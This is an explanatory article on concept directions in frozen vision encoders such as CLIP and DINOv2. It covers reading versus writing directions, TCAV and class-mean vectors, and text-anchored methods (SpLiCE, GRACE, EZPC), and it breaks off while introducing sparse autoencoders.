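# Learned concept directions in frozen vision encoders and how to tell which concepts they represent

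## What a concept direction in a frozen encoder is

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Images with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together, and a simple classifier using only the embeddings can often tell a striped animal from a plain one. A concept vector is a vector in the embedding space that is meant to represent one such property. Researchers call it a concept direction when its length doesn't matter. They fit a set of these vectors to the embeddings of many images, so that each embedding becomes a weighted sum of parts, and they hope that a person can recognise each part as "striped", "water" or "metallic". A person can compare a short list of named amounts with the photograph much more easily than 768 raw numbers. Determining whether a fitted vector represents the concept it is named after is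 harder than fitting it.

### Encoders and why people freeze them

Many current encoders are vision transformers, networks that cut an image into small square patches and compute an embedding for each patch, and often one for the whole image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an encoder that produces 261 embeddings per image, each with 768 numbers. Concept vectors can describe either the patches or the whole image.

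An encoder is frozen when its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed while someone fits concept vectors to its output. Freezing can save computation, because a single pass through a frozen encoder can serve several tasks at once, as *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) points out. It can also reduce the need for new labels. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts concepts and then bases its decision on those concepts alone, and training one from scratch requires concept labels for every image of the task. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains that the post-hoc version avoids this by leaving the encoder frozen, fitting a light projection from embeddings to concept scores with labels borrowed from another dataset or generated by another model, and putting a small classifier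 on top. Freezing also lets researchers study the encoder that people already use. Retraining it together with the concept vectors might produce tidier concepts, but they would reveal little about the original encoder.

Two families of encoder recur in this research. One is OpenAI's CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and compares every image with every text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones. This places images and texts in a shared space, so the embedding of the word "zebra" can serve as a detector for zebras.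 To classify a photograph, CLIP embeds the class names and picks the one most similar to the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million examples ResNet-50 was trained on.

Meta's DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without text (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023). Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same image. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Training also hides some patches from the student, which learns to match the teacher's output for them. The argument for leaving out text is that captions only approximate what an image contains, so an encoder trained on captions may lose detail they don't mention.

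CLIP's text encoder supplies a candidate concept vector for any word. DINOv2 may hold finer visual information, but it was released without a text encoder. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) later described a text encoder trained from scratch to match a frozen DINOv2-type encoder, and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, also has a text encoder aligned after the vision encoder was trained. In the 2024 method, however, text is matched to the output of two new transformer blocks trained on top of the frozen encoder, so a word's vector does not lie in the original embedding space. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead fit a linear map from other vision models' embeddings into CLIP's space, where they can use CLIP's word vectors.

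### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea behind all of this work is that concepts add up. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, give the example of a taxi whose embedding is the sum of a vector for "taxi", a vector for "yellow" and a vector for "metallic". The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions in this way. In symbols,

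x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K + ε

Here x is the embedding of an image or a patch, usually after subtracting a constant vector such as the average embedding. Each dₖ is a concept vector, and the set of K vectors is the dictionary. The coefficient zₖ is the amount of concept k in this embedding. The residual ε is the difference between x and the weighted sum of the concept vectors. Doubling dₖ and halving zₖ gives the same sum, so researchers commonly fix the length of every dₖ at 1.

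Any set of vectors satisfies the equation if ε may be large, so the equation is informative only with further conditions. Fel and colleagues state three: there are far more concept vectors than embedding dimensions, the vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, and only a few coefficients are nonzero at a time. Their dictionary for DINOv2 has 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, with 8 active per patch. They fitted it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary and represents each embedding with only a few of its vectors. The dictionary accounts for more than 88% of the variation in the embeddings, leaving less than 12% in the residual.

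A set of twenty or fifty vectors is easier to read and use, but it cannot meet the first condition, and its residual will generally be larger. For a set this small, the hypothesis reduces to the weaker claim that each chosen concept has a direction and that the concepts' contributions add.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) argues that the three conditions are at most necessary, because a dictionary can satisfy all of them and still consist of vectors that no human would recognise as concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, and found that a substantial fraction simply assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools. The survey separates a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent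 some of them this way. Existing counterexamples count against the strong version, while the weak version is hard to refute. In vision, a direction may also represent a concept for only one kind of picture. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) found that the direction from two to three can differ between handwritten digits and raised fingers.

### Reading directions and writing directions

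Even if the hypothesis holds exactly and someone has found the right vectors, the dot product of an image's embedding with a concept vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries) generally does not equal the amount of that concept in the image. A two-dimensional example is enough to show why.

Let d₁ = (1, 0) stand for "striped" and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for "water". Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they are not at right angles. An image with one unit of stripes and two units of water has the embedding

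x = 1·d₁ + 2·d₂ = (2.2, 1.6)

The dot product of x with d₁ is 2.2, although the coefficient of "striped" is 1. If we remove the stripes and keep the water, the embedding becomes (1.2, 1.6), and its dot product with d₁ is 1.2, although the image has no stripes. In both cases the error is 1.2, which is the amount of water (2) times the dot product of the two concept directions (0.6).

A different vector, w₁ = (1, −0.75), gives the right answer. Its dot product is 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, so it measures stripes and is unaffected by water. Applied to the two images, it gives 1 and 0. The matching vector for water is w₂ = (0, 1.25). The vectors d₁ and d₂ are writing directions, which the embedding moves along when someone adds the concept to the image. The vectors w₁ and w₂ are reading directions, whose dot products with the embedding measure the concept. Here the two directions for "striped",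 d₁ and w₁, are about 37 degrees apart. They would coincide if d₁ and d₂ were at right angles.

In general, if the writing directions are the columns of a matrix, the reading directions are the rows of its inverse. Researchers who decode brain signals use the same relation, and *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* calls the reading directions filters and the writing directions patterns. The reading direction for stripes therefore depends on which other concepts are in the set. Replacing "water" with "grass" will generally change w₁, even though d₁ stays the same. When there are more writing directions than dimensions, no exact linear reading exists for all of them, and a further assumption is needed, such as that few concepts are present at once. An SAE accordingly has two sets of weights, one in its encoder for reading and one in its decoder for writing.

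Reading and writing directions are not interchangeable. Adding the reading direction w₁ to an embedding to make the image "more striped" raises the coefficient of stripes by about 1.56 but also lowers that of water by about 0.94. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the more general point that the two are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as arrays of the same length. If one stretches the second coordinate of the embedding space by a factor of ten, the second entry of every writing direction grows tenfold, while the second entry of every reading direction must shrink tenfold to give the same measurement. The angle between the two, such as the 37 degrees above, therefore depends on a choice of units that the hypothesis does not specify.

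The difference also appears in trained networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of computing a concept activation vector, which is a concept vector obtained from labelled examples. One uses the weights of a linear classifier, or probe, that separates images with the concept from images without it. The other uses the difference between the average embeddings of the two groups. They added known concepts to images, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how the network's internal activations changed when the concept appeared. The probe weights separated the two groups better, while the difference of averages was closer to the true change, at every convolutional layer tested and on all three datasets. The networks were image classifiers trained for the study, not CLIP or DINOv2, but the same explanation applies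 to those encoders. A probe's weights tilt to cancel unrelated variation, just as w₁ tilts to cancel water.

The distinction between reading and writing directions also applies to text embeddings. CLIP's training compares images with texts through a similarity score, and the resulting classifier multiplies text embeddings with image embeddings, so a word's vector is originally a reading direction. Using it to rebuild or edit an embedding assumes that it also works as a writing direction.

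### Four questions about what a vector represents

Even for the right kind of direction, "what does this vector represent?" can mean at least four things: whether its coefficient tracks the concept across images, whether the coefficient is insensitive to other concepts, whether the coefficient changes when only that concept changes, and whether a model built on the encoder uses the direction. A vector that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

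A direction tracks a concept if, across a collection of images, its coefficient tends to be high where the concept is present and low where it is absent. Accuracy on a final task is poor evidence of this. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced learned concept vectors with random ones and still obtained competitive classification accuracy. If the embeddings occupy only m dimensions, then m or more random projections generally preserve all the information in them, and the final classifier can learn to undo the projection even though the random vectors don't represent meaningful concepts.

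A coefficient that tracks its concept may also track others. In the example, the dot product with d₁ rises with both stripes and water. This is hard to notice when the concepts usually occur together. If sky and clouds appear together in nearly every photograph, one vector for the mixture will look like a good detector for either, and only images that contain one without the other can show that the vector mixes them.

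Testing whether a vector responds to a concept requires changing that concept in the image. Suppose most striped fish in a collection swim over coral. A vector for coral would then track "striped" rather well, but painting the stripes off a fish and leaving the coral alone would not change the vector's coefficient. To separate tracking from response, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird's belly that changes from solid to striped. They found that larger dictionaries matched human annotations better but tended to respond less well to the edits, so better tracking does not guarantee better response. Response does not guarantee selectivity either, since a vector for a mixture of stripes and water will react to a change in stripes alone.

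Use is whether a concept affects the output of the model on top of the encoder. Suppose a classifier depends only on the second entry of the embedding. In the example, w₁ still reads stripes perfectly, but adding stripes changes only the first entry, so the classifier's output stays the same. De Senneville and colleagues make this objection to probes in general, since a probe shows that a concept can be read from the embedding but not that the rest of the model uses it. Canizales and colleagues test use by erasing a concept from the embedding and checking whether the prediction changes. For linear classifiers, Fel and colleagues compute use directly by multiplying a concept's average coefficient by the effect of its vector on the output. Some of the vectors that matter for recognising objects were, unexpectedly, active everywhere in the image except on the object.

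Studies of fitted vectors test different ones of these four, but often call whichever they test "interpretability". Klotz and colleagues measure tracking and response, Schmalwasser and colleagues concentrate on tracking, and Fel and colleagues measure use. Other common scores, such as how well a dictionary rebuilds the embeddings or how close to perpendicular its vectors are, measure none of the four directly. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several such scores on vision SAEs and found that the scores correlated neither with one another nor with a test of whether a language model could predict a coefficient from a verbal description of its concept.

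## Fitting vectors to labelled images and to words

The most direct way to get a concept vector is to collect images that show the concept and images that don't, run them through the frozen encoder, and compare the two groups of embeddings. Without labelled images, researchers often start from the CLIP text embedding of a word. Either way, the vector has a name before fitting begins. Fitting can still move the vector away from what the name means, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent this.

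### Probes and the TCAV score

A logistic probe turns an embedding x into an estimated probability that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of the embedding, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b to make the given labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The boundary between "present" and "absent" is where w·x + b is zero, and w is perpendicular to it.

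Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the term concept activation vector (CAV) for such a w in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Someone who wants a vector for "striped" gathers pictures of striped things and random pictures as counterexamples, then trains a linear classifier on their activations in one layer of the network. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

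Their purpose was to find out whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes. If h(x) is the zebra score and v is the CAV scaled to length 1, the sensitivity of the score to stripes is the rate at which h changes when the activations move a tiny step along v:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random counterexamples. They keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

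They also inspected the vectors by sorting images. The three pictures of stripes most similar to a CAV for "CEO" were all pinstripes. The vector had encoded what chief executives wear, along with whatever else the example photographs had in common.

When the network is a frozen encoder with a linear classifier on top, the gradient ∇h is the same for every image. A single CAV therefore gives a TCAV score of either 0 or 1, and the size of the dot product is more informative than the score. Although a probe's weights are a reading direction, S(x) treats v as a writing direction, since it measures how h changes when the embedding moves along v.

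### The difference of class means

Pahde and colleagues call the difference between the two groups' average embeddings a Pattern-CAV. They derive it by reversing the probe's regression, predicting each entry of the embedding from the label t instead of the label from the embedding. The least-squares slope for entry i is cov(xᵢ, t) / var(t). When t is always 0 or 1, this equals the average of xᵢ over images with the concept minus its average over images without it. The calculation has no penalty strength to tune, while a probe's direction can change with the penalty and, when examples are few, with the random seed.

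A small example shows what each method recovers. Let s be +1 for a striped animal and −1 for a plain one, and let n be the brightness of the photograph, which varies around zero independently of s. Stripes move the embedding along (1, 0) and brightness moves it along (1, 1):

x = s·(1, 0) + n·(1, 1) = (s + n, n)

The weight vector (1, −1) gives (s + n) − n = s, so it measures stripes exactly at any brightness. If brightness varies widely, only a boundary parallel to (1, 1) separates the two groups, so a probe trained on these images will learn this weight vector. The vector is 45 degrees from the writing direction (1, 0). The difference between the class averages, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), is (2, 0), which points along the writing direction.

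Real embeddings also vary in other ways. If the brightness term has variance 1 along the (1, 1) direction and noise adds variance σ² in every direction, the best weights are (1, −1/(1 + 2σ²)), by a theorem of Pahde and colleagues. Without noise, the weights are (1, −1). With σ² = 0.5, they are (1, −0.5), which is only about 27 degrees from the writing direction but no longer cancels brightness completely.

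The 45-degree gap can make a TCAV result wrong. If a classifier again uses only the embedding's second entry, here h(x) = −x₂, adding stripes cannot affect it. But the dot product of its gradient, (0, −1), with the probe weight, (1, −1), is 1 for every image, so TCAV would classify every image as positively sensitive to stripes. The class-mean difference gives the correct sensitivity, 0. In a similar simulation, Pahde and colleagues found that the probe-based sensitivity varied with the angle of the distractor (any variation unrelated to the concept), even though the classifier did not depend on the concept.

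They also compared the two kinds of vector as tools for correcting trained networks. A VGG16 had learned to rely on timestamps that the researchers had added to photographs of melanoma. They fine-tuned it with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp vector, then used a standard attribution method to measure how much of the prediction came from the timestamp. This share fell from 62% to 26% with the class-mean difference, but only to between 54% and 60% with various probes. In two other architectures, no vector reduced the share by more than a few percentage points, so using a better vector doesn't guarantee that the correction will work well.

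### When concepts occur together

The class-mean difference recovers the writing direction only if other properties have the same average in both classes. Suppose striped animals tend to appear in brighter photographs, so that the average of n is 0.5 for striped animals and −0.5 for plain ones. The class averages become (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and their difference is (3, 1), about 18 degrees from the writing direction. Collecting more images of the same kind does not help, because they will have the same correlation. The probe weight (1, −1) still recovers s exactly, but only because this example has no other noise. With real photographs, a probe can also use the correlated property to predict the label.

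In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found this kind of tilt in networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes. They used Pattern-CAVs throughout. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie" or "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar vectors, and the cosine similarities between vectors resembled the correlations between labels.

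Their remedy is to fit all the vectors at once with a penalty on the squared cosine similarity of every pair. Within 300 rounds of training, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly so, and they separated images with and without each concept almost as well as before. The researchers measured this separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. When they used the vectors to edit faces with a generative model, the original "necktie" vector could add a moustache as well as a necktie, while the adjusted one added only a necktie.

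This is useful for editing, but the true directions may not be perpendicular. In the example, the true writing directions of stripes and brightness are 45 degrees apart, so a penalty that pushes the fitted vectors to 90 degrees must move at least one of them away from its true direction. AUROC would not reveal the error, because the vector (1, −1) has a perfect AUROC and is still 45 degrees off. A joint regression of the embedding on stripes and brightness recovers both directions exactly in this example, but it requires knowing that brightness is the distractor and measuring it in each image.

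### Rebuilding an embedding from a fixed vocabulary

CLIP's classifier uses a word's vector as a reading direction. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) instead used text embeddings as writing directions, rebuilding each image embedding as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings.

Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after removal of near-duplicates. It cannot be used as it stands, because CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate narrow cones. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from each image and the average concept embedding from each word, and rescale the results to length 1. With the centred word vectors as the columns of a matrix C and the centred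 image embedding z, the coefficients a are the solution of

minimise ‖Ca − z‖² + 2λ‖a‖₁, with every coefficient at least 0

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, 2λ times the sum of the coefficients, drives most of them to zero. In the experiments, between 5 and 20 words remained per image. The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. Allowing negative coefficients improved the reconstruction slightly but made the selected words match human captions less closely.

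This procedure assumes that CLIP adds concepts up. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and approximated the combined image's embedding by a weighted sum of the two original embeddings. For ImageNet pictures, the best weights were nearly equal (0.48 and 0.45), and the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the actual embedding. This moderately supports the assumption for objects that sit side by side, but the experiment didn't test whether properties such as "striped" and "metallic" add up on a single object.

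Each column of C is fixed, so training cannot detach it from its word, and the uncertainty is in the coefficients. Embeddings rebuilt from the words were often no closer to CLIP's originals than embeddings rebuilt from random vectors, but they did far better in zero-shot classification, where CLIP classifies images using only the class names. Bhalla and colleagues take this to mean that the words capture the meaning of the image and leave out the rest. Another possible reason for the poor reconstruction is that a text embedding is trained as a reading direction and is a poor writing direction, even after centring.

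Zero-shot accuracy also depends on whether the vocabulary contains the class names. Adding the ImageNet names raised accuracy considerably, since few one- or two-word phrases identify a class as specific as the red-breasted merganser. Later comparisons were less favourable to SpLiCE than the original ones. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) measured 43% accuracy on ImageNet for SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings, against 62% for CLIP's own.

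### Weights drawn from visual evidence

SpLiCE solves a separate optimisation problem for each image. GRACE, the method of Peirone and colleagues, trains one procedure on many images and then applies it to new ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and every word in the vocabulary. This is the visual evidence.
2. Multiply each similarity by a number between 0 and 1, which a small neural network calculates from the image embedding. This gate reduces the many weak matches that synonyms produce.
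3. Convert the results into positive weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function.
4. Form the weighted sum of the word vectors and apply a learned orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the whole vocabulary but leaves the angles between words unchanged.

Training doesn't require the rebuilt embedding to equal the original, since text vectors and image vectors lie in different regions. One loss makes each rebuilt embedding more similar to its own original than to the originals of other images. Another, called isometry, encourages the cosine similarity between any two images to stay the same after rebuilding. Further terms favour a small number of large weights and, using category labels, similar weights for images of the same category.

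The isometry loss alone does not fix the orientation of the rebuilt embeddings, because rotating them all together leaves their similarities to one another unchanged. The comparison with the original embeddings fixes it. The visual evidence connects each weight to its word. The gate can shrink a positive similarity but never enlarge it, so a word with no similarity to the image cannot gain evidence from training. A loosely related word can still receive a large weight if the gate suppresses competing words.

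GRACE seems to describe some images with words that are only associated with the objects in them. Its strongest concept for ImageNet's rickshaws was "tokyo", followed by "flower delivery", and oscilloscopes activated "casio g". These associations may come from CLIP, the captions that supplied the vocabulary, or the photographs themselves. GRACE reached 48% accuracy on ImageNet, five points above SpLiCE. In a benchmark where people judged how similar pairs of videos were, similarities computed from GRACE's concept weights had a rank correlation of 0.56 with those judgements, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE.

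### A matrix that starts from text

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents EZPC, a method that adjusts the word vectors themselves. EZPC starts with a matrix Φ whose m columns are the text embeddings of phrases such as "has feathers" and "made of metal". Training then adjusts a second matrix, A, which begins as a copy of Φ.

For an image embedding v and the text embedding t of a class name, written as rows, the concept scores are vA and tA. The class score is their dot product, vAAᵀtᵀ. Each concept contributes one term to this sum, so the concepts that contributed most to a prediction are easy to list. Computing the scores takes one matrix multiplication, so EZPC is almost as fast as CLIP, whereas the full SpLiCE pipeline took about 59 times as long per image.

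Training minimises L_match + λL_recon. The matching loss is the average squared difference between the entries of A and those of Φ, which are both d × m matrices:

L_match = (1/dm) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Φᵢⱼ)²

The reconstruction loss compares the class probabilities from the concept scores with CLIP's own. With the class-name embeddings as the rows of T, it is the average over images of

KL( softmax(vAAᵀTᵀ) ‖ softmax(vTᵀ) )

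where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are equal.

The reconstruction loss contains A only in the product AAᵀ. Swapping the columns for "has feathers" and "made of metal" leaves this product unchanged, and so does any rotation that mixes the columns. Therefore, only the starting point and the matching loss can connect a column to a particular word.

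The reconstruction loss was needed for accuracy, but weighting it too heavily made the explanations less relevant. Ozdemir and colleagues trained on 80% of the classes in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then calculated the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes. With the reconstruction loss alone, the result was 0.693, the same as CLIP's. With both losses, it was 0.682. With the matching loss alone, or with no training, accuracy was about 1% on the seen classes and zero on the unseen ones. When they set λ to 100, giving the reconstruction loss much more weight, unrelated concepts appeared among the top explanations.

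At the usual setting, λ = 1, the cosine similarity between a trained column and the text embedding of its own phrase averages 0.65 and ranges from 0.56 to 0.82. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as evidence that the columns have kept their meaning. But the text embeddings of different phrases have an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with one another, because they all lie in the same narrow cone, so a trained column is typically farther from its own phrase than two arbitrary phrases are from each other.

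If many vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of 0.69, their mean has a length of about √0.69 ≈ 0.83, and the average cosine between the direction of that mean and the individual vectors is also about 0.83. A single vector used for every phrase, the same for feathers as for metal, would therefore score higher than the trained columns, so their score of 0.65 does not show that anything specific to each phrase has survived. A better test would subtract the shared average and then count how many columns are still closer to their own phrase than to any of the other 4,750. Ozdemir and colleagues do not report similarities between trained columns and other phrases.

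The researchers also report that the images that scored highest for "a red background" had prominent red tones, and that those for "large wings" showed birds. In photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, the strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird 97% of the time, compared with 2% for "a red face". This suggests that at least some columns kept their meaning, though the researchers chose that pair of concepts by hand. In the explanations for the cardinal, "a red head" appeared alongside "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs.

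Removing the ten concepts that contributed most to a prediction changed the predicted class for 17% of images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. This shows that the large terms in the sum affect the prediction, but not that the concepts are named correctly, since shuffling their names would give the same result.

### Learning vectors first and choosing words afterwards

SpLiCE and EZPC use vocabularies of thousands of phrases. Cutting EZPC's vocabulary to 250 randomly selected phrases reduced its agreement with CLIP's top prediction from 93% to 69%. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for small sets that still work, using the images to choose the words.

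They first ask the language model GPT-3 for a large pool of phrases describing visual attributes that distinguish the classes. Separately, they train K unnamed vectors together with a classifier on the class labels. A penalty based on Mahalanobis distance keeps these vectors near the text embeddings, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the text embeddings vary little. They then replace each learned vector in turn with the most similar unused attribute phrase. Finally, they score every image by its cosine similarity to the K chosen phrases and train a new linear classifier on those scores.

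The learned vectors thus only select the words. Every vector in the final model is the exact text embedding of its phrase, so the question about EZPC's columns does not apply. Anything a learned vector captured beyond its nearest phrase is lost. As with any text-anchored vector, it is also unresolved whether similarity to the phrase tracks the attribute in photographs.

On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, this choice of words made a large difference:

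| How the phrases were chosen | 8 phrases | 16 phrases | 32 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling from the pool | 7.0% | 26.0% | 40.6% |
| Nearest to the centres of K clusters of phrases | 16.8% | 21.0% | 32.8% |
| Learned vectors, then nearest phrase | 31.7% | 48.6% | 60.3% |

Raising the number of phrases from 32 to 400 increased accuracy only to 64%. Leaving out the penalty reduced accuracy to 56% with 32 phrases but made no useful difference with 8 or 16.

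With 512 phrases, the same number as the dimensions of CLIP's embedding, random English words classified the birds as well as GPT-3's attributes did. That many words probably preserve almost all the information in the image embedding, like the random vectors that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested. With only 64 phrases, random words did much worse. High accuracy is therefore better evidence that the words were well chosen when the set is small, though even then it shows only that the scores help to separate the classes.

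### Words for encoders without text

In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues extended this use of words to vision encoders that have no matching text encoder. They ran ImageNet's training images through both such an encoder and CLIP, then fitted a linear layer that predicts an image's CLIP embedding from its embedding in the other encoder. Comparing an image with a new word then requires no further training. Canizales and colleagues use the same principle to reach CLIP's word vectors.

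Although the comparison takes place in CLIP's space, it also defines a vector in the original one. If the layer maps an embedding x to Mx + b, the dot product with a word vector c is

c·(Mx + b) = (Mᵀc)·x + c·b

so Mᵀc is the word's reading direction in the original encoder, up to the rescaling that cosine similarity involves. It is not a writing direction. To obtain one from the word, a researcher would need a map from CLIP's space back to the encoder's. Moayeri and colleagues tried this reverse map and found it less effective for comparing words with images.

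Vision transformers trained without labels sorted ImageNet images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy when given only the category names. A linear map is evidently enough to transfer many words from CLIP to these encoders. The map also transfers CLIP's associations, because the word vectors come from CLIP and the map is trained to reproduce CLIP's embeddings.

### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

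Any of these reading directions can serve in a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which computes two sets of scores from the frozen embedding x:

concept scores: c = Wx + a

class scores: y = Vc + b

The rows of W are the reading directions, and the matrix V holds the weight of each concept for each class. The contribution of "striped" to the "zebra" score is the concept score for "striped" times its weight for "zebra", so a person can see which concepts led to a decision and change a score that looks wrong. In some of Yan and colleagues' examples, changing a single similarity by 0.03 corrected the prediction.

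The original post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) builds W from CAVs. Pahde and colleagues otherwise argue for class-mean differences, but they think probe weights are the better choice here. The layer has to detect whether a concept is present, and the final classifier can compensate for directions that differ from the writing directions.

A bottleneck needs a list of concepts and some way to decide which images show them. In a PCBM, annotated images can supply both. Label-free concept bottleneck models take the list from GPT-3, which proposes concepts for each class name, and use CLIP's similarities between images and phrases in place of human labels. Ozdemir and colleagues reused this method's lists, which contain 370 concepts for CUB and 4,751 for ImageNet. VLG-CBM, a later design, uses an object detector that accepts text queries to find the proposed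 concepts in the training images, because a language model's list doesn't establish that a concept is visible in any particular photograph.

Papers on bottlenecks usually report the accuracy of the final classification, often alongside that of a classifier on the raw embeddings. Moayeri and colleagues also tested the concept scores. They built a bottleneck for RIVAL10, a dataset with human labels for 28 attributes, by encoding the attribute names as text, and used the human labels only for testing. The bottleneck classified 93.8% of images correctly, close to the 94.5% reached by a linear classifier given the true attribute labels. However, the concept scores had an AUROC of about 0.8, and for more than a quarter of the attributes it was below 0.75. High classification accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concept scores are accurate, because the final layer can combine 28 imprecise scores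 into a good decision about the class.

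## Fitting vectors without labels

Labels and word lists limit the search to concepts chosen in advance. Researchers can instead look for vectors that reconstruct the embeddings well, then work out what each vector represents. Because the fit uses no information about concepts, the result depends heavily on what the method assumes about the vectors and their coefficients, and two methods can return quite different vectors for the same embeddings.

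### One problem with several constraints

Put the embeddings of n images in the rows of a matrix X, the K concept vectors in the rows of D, and each image's coefficients in the rows of Z. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, treat most unsupervised methods as versions of one problem:

minimise ‖X − ZD‖² over Z and D, subject to a constraint

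Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, so the objective is the total reconstruction error. Minimizing this error alone does not determine a unique set of vectors. If M is any invertible K × K matrix, then (ZM)(M⁻¹D) = ZD, so the vectors in M⁻¹D reconstruct every embedding with the same error as those in D. The embeddings therefore determine at most the space that the vectors span, and the choice of vectors within that space depends on the constraint.

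The stripes and water example, with the same writing directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), shows what each constraint does. Suppose the amounts of stripes and water are never negative, vary independently across images, and have equal variance.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average embedding, then finds perpendicular vectors that each account for as much of the remaining variance as possible. In the example, it returns (2, 1) and (1, −2), the directions of d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂. The first accounts for 80% of the variance and measures stripes and water together, while the second measures which is stronger. Together they reconstruct every embedding exactly, but neither is the direction of a single concept. PCA has the lowest possible squared error for a given number of vectors, but its coefficients can be negative and are rarely zero. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025)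 notes that PCA's reconstructions of activations can contain negative entries even where the network applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of Z and D to be zero or more, so parts can add but not cancel. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, ICE, which applies NMF to the embeddings of all locations in images of one class. ICE then displays each concept as a map of where its coefficient is high. According to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), earlier work found NMF's concepts particularly interpretable, although they reconstruct activations less accurately than PCA's.

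In the example, all embeddings lie in the wedge between d₁ and d₂. NMF could return these two vectors, but it could also return (1, 0) and (0, 1), because their wider wedge contains the narrower one. With the second pair, the coefficients are just the entries of the embedding. NMF also needs non-negative embeddings, which rules out CLIP and DINOv2 unless one allows negative entries in D and requires only Z to be non-negative.

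Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for coefficients that are statistically independent. It first rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, which leaves only a rotation to choose. A sum of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian (bell-shaped) than the quantities themselves, so ICA picks the rotation whose coefficients are farthest from Gaussian. In the example, this recovers d₁ and d₂, up to order, sign and length, provided the amounts aren't Gaussian. Concepts that occur together, such as sky and clouds, aren't independent, so their vectors can be wrong.

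The remaining constraint is sparsity, a limit on how many vectors each image may use. If most photographs show stripes or water but not both, most embeddings lie along two rays, and a method that may use only one vector per image has to place its vectors along those rays. K-means clustering is an extreme case because it represents each embedding by a single vector with a coefficient of 1, so it cannot express how much of a concept is present.

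### Sparse autoencoders

Solving for the best sparse coefficients separately for every image is slow when the dictionary is large. An SAE trains an encoder that computes them in one step. In the standard form, which Chiaburu and colleagues apply to patches, the encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

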